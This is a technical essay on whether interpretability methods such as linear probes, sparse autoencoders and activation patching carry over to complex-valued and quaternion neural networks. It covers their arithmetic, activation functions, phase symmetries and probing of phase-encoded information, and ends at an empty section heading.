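# Do Interpretability Tools Transfer to Complex-Valued and Quaternion Neural Networks?

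## How complex-valued and quaternion networks compute

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (the activations of the layer before it), multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is useful. In most networks, all of these numbers are real. In a complex-valued network, the activations, and usually the weights, have a real part and an imaginary part. A quaternion network uses numbers with one real part and three imaginary parts. Both are called hypercomplex networks, as are networks that use larger number systems. Researchers were already studying complex-valued networks in the early 1990s, but deep versions needed basic components that were developed later. *Deep Complex Networks* (Trabelsi, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2017) supplied several of them,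 including methods for normalizing complex activations and initializing complex weights.

Interpretability is the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Its tools mostly grew up around real-valued networks. Five of them matter here:

- A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some property, say the tense of a sentence, from a network's activations. Success means that the property is there to be read, though the network may make no use of it.
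- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each direction stands for one thing a person can name.
- Attribution assigns each input, such as a pixel or a word, a share of the responsibility for an output.
- Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state during a run, often with the state from a run on a different input. The researcher then observes how the output changes.
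- Circuit analysis traces a behaviour to specific components of the network and the paths between them.

An activation in a real-valued network has only a magnitude and a sign. A complex activation has a magnitude and an angle, and a quaternion activation has a magnitude, an angle and an axis. The product of two quaternions depends on their order.

### Complex numbers and one complex layer

A complex number z = x + iy has a real part x and an imaginary part y, where i² = −1. It can also be described by its magnitude |z| = √(x² + y²), which is its distance from the origin in the plane, and its phase θ, which is its angle from the positive real axis, so that z = |z|(cos θ + i sin θ). Both descriptions carry the same information, but neither |z| nor θ is a linear function of x and y, which matters for any tool that reads activations linearly. A real number's phase is 0° if the number is positive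 and 180° if it is negative.

The rule for multiplication is

(a + ib)(x + iy) = (ax − by) + i(ay + bx).

When two complex numbers are multiplied, their magnitudes multiply and their phases add. For example, multiplying 1 + i (magnitude √2, phase 45°) by 2i (magnitude 2, phase 90°) gives −2 + 2i, which is twice as long and a quarter turn further counterclockwise. A complex weight can therefore only scale and rotate an activation.

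Multiplication by a complex weight is a restricted kind of linear map, as Kumar (2026) points out in *When do complex-valued neural networks help?* An arbitrary linear map from one pair of real numbers to another has four free entries, while a complex weight has two. Kumar proves that the maps a complex weight can represent are exactly the linear maps that commute with every rotation of the plane, so rotating the input and then multiplying gives the same answer as multiplying and then rotating. A complex layer can be written as a real matrix with repeated entries. It is less flexible than a real layer of the same width, and any advantage it has comes from this constraint.

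Now a layer. With weights W = A + iB and input h = x + iy, where A and B are real matrices and x and y real vectors, the layer computes

Wh = (Ax − By) + i(Bx + Ay)

and applies its nonlinear function to the result. Consider a single output unit with two inputs, 1 + i and 2, and weights i and 1 − i. The first product is i(1 + i) = −1 + i, with magnitude √2 and phase 135°. The second is 2 − 2i, with magnitude 2√2 and phase −45°. These two contributions point in opposite directions, so they partly cancel, and the sum is 1 − i, with magnitude √2. Had their phases agreed, the sum would have been three times as long. Trabelsi and colleagues compare this interference to gating, the mechanism by which some real-valued networks let a signal through or block it. For interpretability it means that an input's effect on a unit depends on the phases of the other inputs as well as on their size.

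A real-valued layer that maps 512 numbers to 512 numbers has 262,144 weights. If the inputs and outputs are each grouped into 256 complex numbers, the layer has 65,536 complex weights, or 131,072 real numbers, half as many. Computation does not fall in the same way, because a complex multiplication takes four real ones. At about equal parameter counts, the complex image classifiers that Trabelsi and colleagues built used roughly 1,030 million operations per image, compared with 265 million for the real-valued ones.

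Trabelsi and colleagues store complex values in an ordinary real array, with the real parts in the first half and the imaginary parts in the second. SpeechBrain's *Complex and Quaternion Neural Networks*, a tutorial for an open-source speech toolkit, describes the same layout and notes that the same array counts as real or complex depending on the layer that processes it. An interpretability tool will therefore run on such a network without raising an error, but nothing in the array marks which coordinates belong together. In a layer of width 512, for example, coordinates 3 and 259 are the real and imaginary parts of one number.

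### What the activation function does to phase

Real-valued networks commonly use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Complex numbers are not divided into positive and negative in this way, so there is no single obvious way to extend ReLU to them. By Liouville's theorem, a function that is bounded and complex-differentiable over the whole plane must be constant, so every useful activation function lacks at least one of these properties. Kumar notes that training works well enough without complex differentiability, since gradient descent needs only the derivatives with respect to the real and imaginary parts.

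Three versions of ReLU come up most often:

- modReLU(z) = ReLU(|z| + b) · z/|z|, where b is a learned real number. It thresholds the magnitude and leaves the phase alone. A negative b creates a dead zone of radius |b| around the origin.
- CReLU(z) = ReLU(x) + i ReLU(y). It applies ReLU to the real part and the imaginary part separately.
- zReLU(z) = z if the phase lies between 0° and 90°, and 0 otherwise.

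Take z = −3 + 4i, with magnitude 5 and phase about 127°. With b = −1, modReLU shortens it to magnitude 4 and returns −2.4 + 3.2i, still at 127°. CReLU deletes the negative real part and returns 4i, which also has magnitude 4 but has swung round to 90°. zReLU returns 0. Other inputs bring out other differences:

| Input | modReLU (b = −1) | CReLU | zReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 + 4i (53°) | 2.4 + 3.2i | 3 + 4i | 3 + 4i |
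| −3 + 4i (127°) | −2.4 + 3.2i | 4i | 0 |
| −3 − 4i (233°) | −2.4 − 3.2i | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 + 0.4i (53°) | 0 | 0.3 + 0.4i | 0.3 + 0.4i |

The inputs in the top three rows differ only in phase. modReLU gives outputs of the same magnitude for all three, while CReLU and zReLU pass one input and set another to zero. The input in the bottom row is small, and only modReLU treats small inputs differently from large ones.

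Rotating the input to modReLU by any angle rotates the output by the same angle. This generally isn't true of CReLU and zReLU, because both depend on the real and imaginary axes. In a modReLU network, one can therefore rotate all the incoming weights of a hidden unit by 30° and its outgoing weights back by 30° without changing the network's function. The unit's absolute phase is arbitrary, and only changes in its phase between inputs can be meaningful. A CReLU network does not have this freedom, so a statement such as "the real part of unit 7 is positive" describes how the network works.

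Both kinds are common enough that a result about interpreting one should not be taken as a result about the other. In image classification, Trabelsi and colleagues got much better results with CReLU than with modReLU. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their best CReLU network had an error of 5.59%, compared with 9.50% for zReLU, 22.49% for modReLU and 5.42% for the best real network. The modReLU networks did worst even though they had about 50% more parameters. They guess that successive layers of a feed-forward network may need to discard some phase information, which modReLU cannot do without discarding the whole number. The SpeechBrain tutorial reports that most complex and quaternion networks in the literature apply a real activation function to each component separately. But modReLU began in recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, and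 Altunören (2026), in *Combinatorial capacity of modReLU complex networks*, describes extensive use of it in MRI reconstruction, radar and time-series modelling.

### Quaternions and the Hamilton product

A quaternion has the form q = r + xi + yj + zk, where r, x, y and z are real and i, j and k are three different imaginary units. William Rowan Hamilton's rules for these units are i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1, with ij = k, jk = i and ki = j. *Hypercomplex Widely Linear Processing* (Talebi and Took, 2026) gives a short derivation of the reversed products from these rules. Substituting ij for k in ijk = −1 gives ijij = −1. Multiplying on the left by i and using i² = −1 gives jij = i. Multiplying on the left by j and using j² = −1 then gives ji = −ij = −k.

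Multiplying out all the components gives the Hamilton product. For Q = Qr + Qx i + Qy j + Qz k and P written the same way, Zhang, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fully-Connected Layers with Quaternions*, state it as follows:

- real part: QrPr − QxPx − QyPy − QzPz
- i part: QxPr + QrPx − QzPy + QyPz
- j part: QyPr + QzPx + QrPy − QxPz
- k part: QzPr − QyPx + QxPy + QrPz

The order of multiplication can change a quaternion product. For example, (1 + i)(1 + j) = 1 + i + j + k, but (1 + j)(1 + i) = 1 + i + j − k. Both results have magnitude 2, because the magnitude of a quaternion product is the product of the magnitudes, so they differ only in direction. Talebi and Took show that order makes no difference when the imaginary parts of the two quaternions are parallel, since both numbers then lie in one plane that behaves like the complex numbers.

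Quaternions also have a polar form, with a magnitude, an angle and an axis (a unit vector with components along i, j and k). This form makes them useful for describing rotation in three dimensions. Rotating a vector q by an angle θ about an axis η gives μqμ⁻¹, where μ = cos(θ/2) + η sin(θ/2). For example, a quarter turn about the k axis takes i to j. The order of multiplication matters because the order of rotations does. Giving a book a quarter turn about one edge and then another leaves it in a different position than making the turns in the reverse order.

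An ordinary quaternion layer does not perform this two-sided rotation. It multiplies each input by a weight from one side only, adds up the products, and applies an activation function, usually to each of the four components separately. Take a weight equal to i and an input r + xi + yj + zk. With the weight on the left, the product is −x + ri − zj + yk. Each component has moved to a different slot, and two have changed sign. With the weight on the right, the product is −x + ri + zj − yk. Anyone reading weights out of a quaternion network therefore has to know which convention its builders followed. Zhang and colleagues write the weight on the left, while SpeechBrain describes the product as inputs times weights. (SpeechBrain also offers a separate "spinor" layer for the two-sided rotation.)

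A full quaternion layer works the same way on a larger scale. A real layer that maps 512 real numbers to 2,048 needs 512 × 2,048 = 1,048,576 weights. A quaternion layer of the same size splits the input into four segments of 128 and the output into four of 512, which gives sixteen blocks of connections, one for each pair of segments. The Hamilton product fills all sixteen blocks from four weight matrices, using each matrix four times with different signs. The layer therefore has 262,144 free weights, a quarter of the real layer's number. Because each weight is used in four connections, changing how the i part of the input affects the real part of the output also changes three other connections.

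### Layers that learn their multiplication rule

Quaternions fix the size of the group at four, which is awkward for data with three channels, or five. Zhang and colleagues proposed to let training find the multiplication rule. Their parameterized hypercomplex layer builds its weight matrix as

W = A₁ ⊗ F₁ + A₂ ⊗ F₂ + … + Aₙ ⊗ Fₙ.

The sign ⊗ between matrices stands for the Kronecker product: take the matrix on the left, and replace each entry by that entry times the whole matrix on the right. Each Aᵢ is small, n × n, and each Fᵢ holds ordinary weights, with 1/n of the rows and 1/n of the columns of W. (The subscript is only a counter here, not the imaginary unit.)

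The division of labour is clearest where the rule is already known. For n = 4, the Hamilton product is the special case in which every entry of the Aᵢ is 0, 1 or −1. A₁ is the identity matrix. A₂ is

| | from r | from i | from j | from k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| to r | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| to i | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to j | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| to k | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

which is the rule for multiplying by i from the left, with the same shuffle and the same two sign changes as in the example above. So the Aᵢ determine which component of the input feeds which component of the output, and with what sign and strength, while the Fᵢ hold the weights that this pattern reuses. In a parameterized layer the entries of the Aᵢ are free real numbers. With n = 1 the layer reduces to an ordinary real one. The extra cost is n³ numbers, so for the layer from 512 to 2,048 with n = 4 the total is 262,208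 in place of 262,144.

*PHNNs* (Grassucci, Zhang and Comminiello, 2021) extended the method to convolutional layers, which are common in image and audio networks. This made it possible to process colour images with n = 3, one component for each colour. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a 50-layer network with n = 3 reached 68.6% accuracy with 9.6 million parameters, against 68.0% for a real network with 25.7 million. The paper also reports a lead of more than four points on the smaller CIFAR-100 set with a 152-layer network, but this result deserves some caution because the real 152-layer baseline scored 62.1%, below the real 50-layer network's 65.5%.

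The learned Aᵢ don't reliably show what rule a network has found, because different Aᵢ can give the same W. For example, doubling every entry of A₁ and halving every entry of F₁ leaves W unchanged. More generally, any invertible mixing of the Aᵢ among themselves can be cancelled by a matching mixing of the Fᵢ. Both papers tried the layer on artificial data generated with the Hamilton product, and in both the error fell quickly towards zero. Grassucci and colleagues take this to mean that the layer has learned the right matrices, but strictly, a low error shows only that W is right. A trained layer with unfamiliar Aᵢ may therefore still be computing the Hamilton product.

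A learned multiplication rule may also match no standard algebra. *Demystifying the Hypercomplex* (Comminiello, Grassucci and colleagues, 2024) describes how larger number systems lose familiar laws. Quaternions lose commutativity, the eight-part octonions also lose associativity, and in the sixteen-part sedenions the magnitude of a product no longer always equals the product of the magnitudes. The number of parts does not alone determine which laws hold, since the tessarines, another four-part system, do commute. A learned rule need not keep any of these laws. If it does not preserve magnitudes, "magnitude" and "phase" may not be natural quantities to measure in that layer, and there is no particular reason to expect a tool designed around them to work.

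### Where these networks are in use

Complex-valued networks are best suited to data that arrive in complex form. Radio receivers record two numbers per sample, which together give a signal's amplitude and phase. Radar and MRI scanners also produce complex measurements, and a Fourier transform turns a sound recording into complex numbers, one for each frequency at each moment. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Complex Speech Spectrograms* (2025) covers work on this kind of audio data. In music transcription, Trabelsi and colleagues' deep complex network reached an average precision of 72.9%, compared with 69.6% for a real-valued network with somewhat more parameters.

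Quaternion networks suit data in groups of three or four. For a colour image, red, green and blue usually go on the three imaginary axes, and the real part is set to zero. A common format for surround sound has four channels, one for each component of a quaternion. Quaternion networks also suit rotation, for example in predicting a robot's next movement. Beyond these uses, Zhang and colleagues put parameterized layers into the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and tested it on machine translation.

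Complex arithmetic helps on some tasks and not others, and Kumar provides some of the most careful evidence on which. On simulated radio signals that encoded information only in phase, a complex network reached 82.1% accuracy, while a real network that received only magnitudes stayed at chance. On signals that also used amplitude, the magnitude-only network did slightly better than the complex one, 52.4% to 50.9%. On RadioML, a benchmark of radio signals, a complex network beat the best real one by 22.9 percentage points when both used the training settings that suited the complex network. The gap shrank to 2.5 points when each used settings that suited it. A complex network's higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it relies on phase, and researchers who examine its internals may find that it does not.

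Adoption outside these niches has been slow. Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the limited spread of complex-valued networks to heavy computation and unstable training, and Young (2026) also notes that they take longer to train. For quaternion networks, *Quaternion Approximate Networks for Enhanced Image Classification and Oriented Object Detection* (2025) points to computational cost and the same shortage of well-behaved activation functions that Liouville's theorem imposes on complex-valued ones. Devadas, Hiremani and colleagues (2025) discuss training complexity, the lack of standardized frameworks, and interpretability in *Hypercomplex neural networks*, a review of the field.

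## Rewriting a hypercomplex network as a real one

A hypercomplex network is a real network in compact notation, which is the strongest argument that interpretability tools transfer. Multiplying by a complex or quaternion weight is a linear map on the real components, so any tool that accepts real vectors and matrices will run. But in some of these networks the real coordinates are partly arbitrary, so the results of a tool that reads them one at a time can depend on the notation.

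### Complex and quaternion layers as real matrices

Multiplying x + iy by a complex weight a + ib is the same as multiplying the pair (x, y) by the real matrix with rows (a, −b) and (b, a). For example, (2 + i)(1 + 3i) = 2 + 6i + i − 3 = −1 + 7i. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 2) takes (1, 3) to (2 − 3, 1 + 6), which is (−1, 7). A complex layer is a large real matrix made of these 2×2 blocks, one for each weight.

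Lopez, Grassucci and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explaining Hypercomplex Neural Networks*, write out the quaternion version. A weight W₀ + W₁i + W₂j + W₃k on the left of its input becomes a 4×4 block with four free numbers:

| | from r | from i | from j | from k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| to r | W₀ | −W₁ | −W₂ | −W₃ |
| to i | W₁ | W₀ | −W₃ | W₂ |
| to j | W₂ | W₃ | W₀ | −W₁ |
| to k | W₃ | −W₂ | W₁ | W₀ |

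Moving the weight to the right of the input reverses only the signs of the six off-diagonal entries in the matrix's lower-right 3×3 block. Ordinary linear algebra can therefore handle non-commutative multiplication, since the order of two matrices already matters there. A parameterized hypercomplex layer needs no translation because its formula already produces a real matrix.

The equivalence extends to training. Kumar notes that a real convolution with its weights tied in this pattern follows the same gradients as the complex one, so gradient-based tools can be applied too. Lopez and colleagues mention earlier papers that applied two standard gradient-based attribution methods, Grad-CAM and saliency maps, to parameterized hypercomplex networks, though only to a handful of examples.

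Real networks can also learn something close to complex arithmetic on their own. *Hybrid Real- and Complex-valued Neural Network Architecture* (2025) describes a real-valued network in which part of a layer had learned approximately the weight pattern of complex multiplication, while eight other outputs of the same layer had not. Researchers who study real networks may therefore have seen complex multiplication without recognizing it.

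The activation functions do not convert as directly as the weights. In the rewritten network, modReLU scales both coordinates of a pair by a factor that depends on the pair's length, so each output depends on both inputs, whereas ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. *On Complex Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) notes that complex convolution is a restricted real convolution, but that the activation and pooling layers connect the two channels. A tool that assumes every coordinate is a neuron with its own on-off threshold will run on a modReLU network, but that assumption will be false.

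### Rewriting a real layer as a complex one

The translation also works in the other direction, with one addition. A complex weight can rotate and scale the plane, but it cannot stretch one axis by 3 and leave the other alone. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairy2i*, prove that the conjugate x̄ (the same number with the sign of its imaginary part reversed) supplies everything that is missing. Any real linear map R from 2m numbers to 2n numbers equals

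y = Ux + Wx̄

for exactly one pair of complex matrices U and W. Such a map is "widely linear". To find U and W, cut R into four equal blocks, with R₁₁ and R₁₂ on top and R₂₁ and R₂₂ below:

- U = ½(R₁₁ + R₂₂) + ½i(R₂₁ − R₁₂)
- W = ½(R₁₁ − R₂₂) + ½i(R₁₂ + R₂₁)

The proof uses real coordinates, where U contributes a matrix with block rows (Re U, −Im U) and (Im U, Re U), and W contributes one with block rows (Re W, Im W) and (Im W, −Re W). Setting the sum of these two matrices equal to R gives four equations for four unknown real matrices, and the formulas above are the only solution.

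For example, the map that stretches the horizontal axis by 3 has a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. The formulas give U = 2 and W = 1, so the map is 2z + z̄, which we can check by expanding 2(x + iy) + (x − iy) = 3x + iy. As z moves around the unit circle, 2z and z̄ rotate in opposite directions. Their sum has length 3 when they point the same way and length 1 when they point opposite ways, so the map turns the circle into an ellipse, whereas with W = 0 it would remain a circle.

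Wang and colleagues use the theorem to convert existing language models to complex form before compressing them. If a layer has an odd width, they add a coordinate fixed at zero. The conversion does not change the attention scores, which determine how much each word draws on each other word. This is because the original score, a dot product of two real vectors, equals the real part of the Hermitian product of the corresponding complex vectors (the sum of the products of each entry's conjugate in one vector and the matching entry in the other).

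The theorem holds for any way of pairing up the coordinates, so one can write the linear layers of almost any real network in complex notation. Doing so reveals nothing about what the network has learned. A standard complex layer is the special case in which W is zero.

The theorem also shows how editing the real form can go wrong. Suppose a researcher tests the importance of a single connection by zeroing the upper right entry in the block for 2 + i. The new block has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), which does not represent any complex number. By the formulas, it is the map (2 + i/2)z + (i/2)z̄, which a standard complex layer cannot compute. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a change that training could not have made. Zeroing the whole complex weight avoids this problem.

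### The freedom to rotate a hidden unit

The real form also hides the phase symmetry of modReLU networks, which is the freedom to rotate a hidden unit's output and undo the rotation in its outgoing weights. If the output h is multiplied by e^{iθ}, the complex number with magnitude 1 and phase θ, and each outgoing weight v is multiplied by e^{−iθ}, the next layer still receives vh.

Suppose a unit outputs 4 on pictures of cats and 4i on pictures of dogs, and its outgoing weight is v = 1 − i. Someone who reads the two real coordinates would conclude that one detects cats and the other detects dogs. Rotating the unit by 45° changes its outputs to about 2.8 + 2.8i for cats and −2.8 + 2.8i for dogs, and changes the outgoing weight to about −1.4i. The next layer still receives 4 − 4i for a cat, but the imaginary part of the unit's output is now the same for both animals, and the sign of the real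 part separates them. The rotation preserves only the magnitude of both outputs, which is 4, and the 90° angle between them.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general rule that if transforming an activation function's input is equivalent to transforming its output, one can apply the input transformation to the incoming weights and biases and undo the output transformation in the outgoing weights. Real networks have such symmetries too. One can flip the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, or multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. These symmetries cause much less trouble when interpreting individual neurons. Rescaling a ReLU unit does not change which inputs activate it, and a tanh unit has only two equivalent versions, whereas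 a modReLU unit has one for every phase angle.

Each unit in a modReLU layer can have its own angle, with the following effects:

| Quantity | When each unit rotates by its own angle |
| --- | --- |
| Real or imaginary part of a unit | changes |
| Phase of a unit on one input | changes |
| Phase difference between two units on one input | changes |
| Magnitude of a unit | stays the same |
| Change in a unit's phase from one input to another | stays the same |
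| Cosine similarity of the layer's outputs on two inputs | stays the same |

The phase difference between two units is arbitrary unless one includes the outgoing weights. The phases of the products vh determine whether the two units reinforce each other or cancel in the next layer, and those products do not change. Cosine similarity also stays the same because, in the real coordinates, these rotations preserve all lengths and angles.

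CReLU removes the freedom to multiply a unit by any complex factor. A factor u passes through CReLU only if CReLU(uz) = u·CReLU(z) for every z. Setting z = 1 gives CReLU(u) = u, so neither part of u can be negative. Setting z = i gives CReLU(iu) = iu, and because the real part of iu is minus the imaginary part of u, the imaginary part of u cannot be positive either. So u must be a positive real number, which is the same rescaling that ordinary ReLU networks allow. The two parts of a CReLU unit are therefore about as meaningful as two neurons in an ordinary ReLU network. Quaternion layers that apply ReLU to each component lose the freedom in the same way.

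Which case applies can differ between versions of the same architecture, so each version has to be checked. *Fourier Transformers for Latent Crystallographic Diffusion and Generative Modeling* (2026) describes a complex Transformer with two options for one of its nonlinear steps. One acts on the real and imaginary parts separately, and the other multiplies each complex number by a real number, which preserves phase.

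Phase symmetry relates different weights that compute the same function. It holds with or without biases, because the bias rotates with the incoming weights, and it holds even if the function treats rotated inputs differently. It is easy to confuse with a property of some networks' overall function, that rotating the whole input rotates the output by the same angle. *PHALAR* (2026), which presents a model of musical audio, omits biases from its complex layers to secure this property, since a fixed bias would not rotate with the input. Hioki (2026), in *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers*, gives a machine-checked proof of the property for a family of attention layers.

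### When many layers share one stream

In a Transformer, each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. One cannot rotate a coordinate of the stream for one layer alone, because the other layers would still add unrotated contributions to it. According to *ARO* (2026), real-valued Transformers often use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and commutes with rotations, so one can apply a single rotation to every matrix that touches the stream without changing the function.

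The complex version of RMSNorm in *PHALAR* divides all the entries by one real number computed from their magnitudes, so the same reasoning applies. If the activation functions act only inside the layers, the stream can undergo any unitary transformation, meaning any complex linear map that preserves lengths. Such a map can rotate the phase of each coordinate separately, but it can also mix coordinates with one another, so even the magnitude of a single coordinate is arbitrary. Normalization that subtracts the mean of the coordinates allows fewer transformations. It still permits rotating every coordinate by the same angle, but generally not by different angles.

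Sharing also helps interpretation. In a plain stack of modReLU layers, each layer has its own angles, so comparing the phase of a unit in layer 3 with that of a unit in layer 9 is pointless. In a shared stream, the same transformation applies at every depth. It therefore preserves the magnitude and phase of the Hermitian product between the stream after layer 3 and the stream after layer 9, so it makes sense to ask how far the whole vector has turned between those layers.

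Some networks with mostly complex parameters have a real residual stream. Hioki trained one on Path-X, a task that requires judging whether points in an image are connected, given the image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels. Complex numbers account for 91.6% of its trainable parameters, but the vector that passes from block to block is real. The model reached 92.7% accuracy, while a version with the phases in its recurrence fixed at zero never did better than chance. Tools built for real residual streams apply to this network directly, but the phase it depends on is inside the blocks, so someone who examined only the stream would miss it.

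### A rotation test for tools

These symmetries provide a test for any interpretability tool. One runs the tool on a trained network, rotates the network's hidden units, or its stream, in a way that leaves its function unchanged, and runs the tool again. The second result has to be translated back into the old coordinates, because a direction that the tool finds should rotate along with the units. Other properties, such as which inputs that direction responds to, should stay the same. If the translated result differs from the first, and by more than the variation between two runs on the same network when the tool involves random training, then the tool was partly measuring an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

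In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) ran a test of this kind on real-valued networks, multiplying the last hidden layer by an invertible matrix and compensating in the output weights. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. About eight of each vector's ten nearest neighbours remained among its nearest ten. Cain's matrices could stretch some directions more than others, which phase rotations cannot do, so a tool based on cosine similarity fails Cain's test but passes the one for phase.

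Cosine similarity can still fail under rotation in a real network if the rotation acts before the activation function. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) contains a toy example with four hidden units whose preferred input directions lie 90° apart. Rotating all four directions by the same angle, in both the incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. But for two inputs 60° apart, the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is 0.5 if both inputs fall between the same two preferred directions, and 0.75 if they lie 30° on either side of one preferred direction. Arbitrary coordinates can therefore be a problem in real networks too, but modReLU introduces the problem in every hidden unit, whatever the weights.

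One objection to reading the test too strictly is that training may favour certain coordinates even when the architecture does not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied this in a real-valued Transformer with 200 million parameters. In theory, the individual coordinates of its residual stream should have had no special significance, but in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. They measured the effect by kurtosis, a statistic for heavy tails that should be 3 if features point in random directions. Kurtosis was far higher than 3 in the model's original coordinates and fell to almost exactly 3 when they viewed the same activations in randomly rotated coordinates.

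Elhage and colleagues then rotated every matrix that touched the stream, in a version of the model with RMSNorm. The loss barely changed, so the function did not depend on the special coordinates. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned equally well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They concluded provisionally that the extreme values were caused by Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's update separately. Small models trained without Adam do not develop the extreme values, which supports this conclusion.

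The same could happen to phase. According to *Complex Numbers* (2025), a page in the documentation for the widely used software library PyTorch, AdamW (a common variant of Adam) updates the real and imaginary parts of a complex parameter as two separate real parameters. For a gradient of 3 + 0.1i, whose phase is about 2°, Adam's first step divides each part by its own size, which gives 1 + i, with a phase of 45°. Rotating the unit beforehand would have changed the direction of the step relative to the unit. Training may therefore line features up with the real and imaginary axes in a modReLU network, even though the architecture treats all phases alike. This is an inference from how the algorithm works and from the results on real-valued Transformers, not a measurement on a complex network.

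A tool that fails the rotation test could still be useful in such a network, since features aligned with the axes would be easier to find. But the user would need separate evidence that the features are aligned, such as phases that cluster near multiples of 90°. The tool would also describe a by-product of training that the network's function does not require.

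## Linear probes and information held in phase

A linear probe passes the rotation test almost automatically. Rotating the hidden units is an invertible linear map on the real coordinates, so a probe trained on the rotated activations can make the same predictions with rotated weights. The usual penalty on squared weights doesn't change this, because rotation preserves lengths, but a penalty on absolute weights does, because it favours weight vectors that lie along the axes. However, a linear probe can completely miss magnitudes and phase differences, because they are not weighted sums of the coordinates.

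### What a linear probe can read

To probe a complex layer h = x + iy, a researcher would normally stack the real parts x and the imaginary parts y into one real vector and train a score of the form a·x + b·y, plus a constant. Now combine the weights into one complex vector, w = a + ib. The Hermitian product of w and h, written wᴴh, is

wᴴh = (a·x + b·y) + i(a·y − b·x).

The real linear probe's score is Re(wᴴh), the real part of the complex-linear probe's output wᴴh. Real linear probes are therefore exactly the real parts of complex-linear probes. If the target is a real number or a yes-or-no label, using a real probe loses no expressive power.

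When the target is complex, real probes are more flexible than a complex-linear probe. Using one real probe for each part of the target gives four free weights per unit, while a complex-linear probe has two. Suppose the target is the conjugate z̄ of a unit z = x + iy whose phase is equally likely to be any angle. Two real probes recover it perfectly, as x and −y, but the best complex-linear probe has a weight of zero. Real probes may therefore succeed where a complex-linear one fails. The complex-linear restriction may still help when labelled examples are scarce and the target rotates with the activations.

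Neither linear probe can recover magnitude, because |z|² = x² + y² is quadratic in the coordinates. If a unit's phase is uniformly random at every magnitude, neither x nor y is correlated with |z|, so the best linear prediction of the magnitude from that unit is a constant.

The phase difference between two units appears in the product of one with the conjugate of the other:

z₁z̄₂ = (x₁x₂ + y₁y₂) + i(y₁x₂ − x₁y₂).

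The phase of this product is the phase of z₁ minus the phase of z₂. Each term multiplies a coordinate of one unit by a coordinate of the other, so the expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each unit when the other is fixed. A bilinear probe is a linear probe trained on such products.

### A label held in a phase difference

Suppose one unit has activation z₁ = e^{iα}, where α is a uniformly random angle, and a second has activation z₂, equal to iz₁ or −iz₁ with equal probability. The probe has to classify whether the second unit is a quarter turn ahead of the first or a quarter turn behind it.

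Adding 180° to α reverses the signs of all four real coordinates without changing the label. For each label, a linear score is therefore as likely to be positive as negative, so a probe with its threshold at zero is right 50% of the time.

The one exception to this argument is a score that is exactly zero for one of the labels. For example, the score x₁ − y₂ is 0 whenever z₂ = iz₁ and 2cos α whenever z₂ = −iz₁. With a threshold slightly above zero, the probe classifies every case of the first kind correctly and almost half of the second, so its accuracy approaches 75%. No positive threshold can do better, because a score that is symmetric around zero exceeds it at most half the time, and the same holds for negative thresholds. Ordinary training would not find this probe. The average activation is zero for both labels, so the weights that minimize the loss of a logistic regression are all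 zero.

The product z₁z̄₂ is −i in the first case and i in the second, whatever α is, so a linear probe on its real and imaginary parts reaches 100% accuracy. Phase symmetry does not reduce this accuracy, since rotating the two units by different angles only multiplies the product by a fixed complex number, and retraining the probe corrects for that.

The network itself can use this label easily. A complex unit with weights 1 and i computes u = z₁ + iz₂, which is 0 in the first case and 2z₁ in the second. What a linear probe would find after that depends on the activation function:

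- modReLU with b = −1 returns 0 or z₁. The phase of z₁ is still uniformly random, so a linear probe on this output is no better off than before.
- With CReLU, take two units that compute u and −u. Their four real outputs add up to |Re u| + |Im u|, which is 0 in the first case and at least 2 in the second. A linear probe now scores 100%.

In a modReLU network without biases, a label like this can stay hidden from linear probes at every layer until an operation takes a magnitude. In a CReLU network, a linear probe can sometimes detect it one layer later. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a complex-valued network lacks a piece of information or does not use it. Real-valued networks can hide labels, such as whether two features have the same sign, in the same way. But in a complex layer, the relative phases of the inputs determine how much they reinforce or cancel each other,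 so relative phase is a natural place to find information. After a linear probe fails, the next features to try are magnitudes and products with conjugates.

### When the probe does the work

A layer of 256 complex units gives a probe 512 real inputs. Using products instead gives it 65,536, made up of 256 squared magnitudes and the real and imaginary parts of one complex product for each of the 32,640 pairs of units. With fewer labelled examples than inputs, a probe on all the products can generally fit any labelling of its training data, even a random one. Only its accuracy on new examples is informative, and choosing a few units in advance helps by reducing the number of products.

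High accuracy on new examples can still mislead, because the probe's own multiplication may solve the whole task. In differential phase-shift keying, a standard way of sending data by radio, the change of phase from one symbol to the next encodes the bits. Receivers decode them by multiplying each symbol by the conjugate of the one before. A bilinear probe does the same multiplication, so it could decode the raw signal without a network, and it would probably also succeed on a network that had learned nothing, as long as the network passed its input along. The obvious controls are to train the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network, and to credit training only with the accuracy gained over both.

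### Distance and direction in real language models

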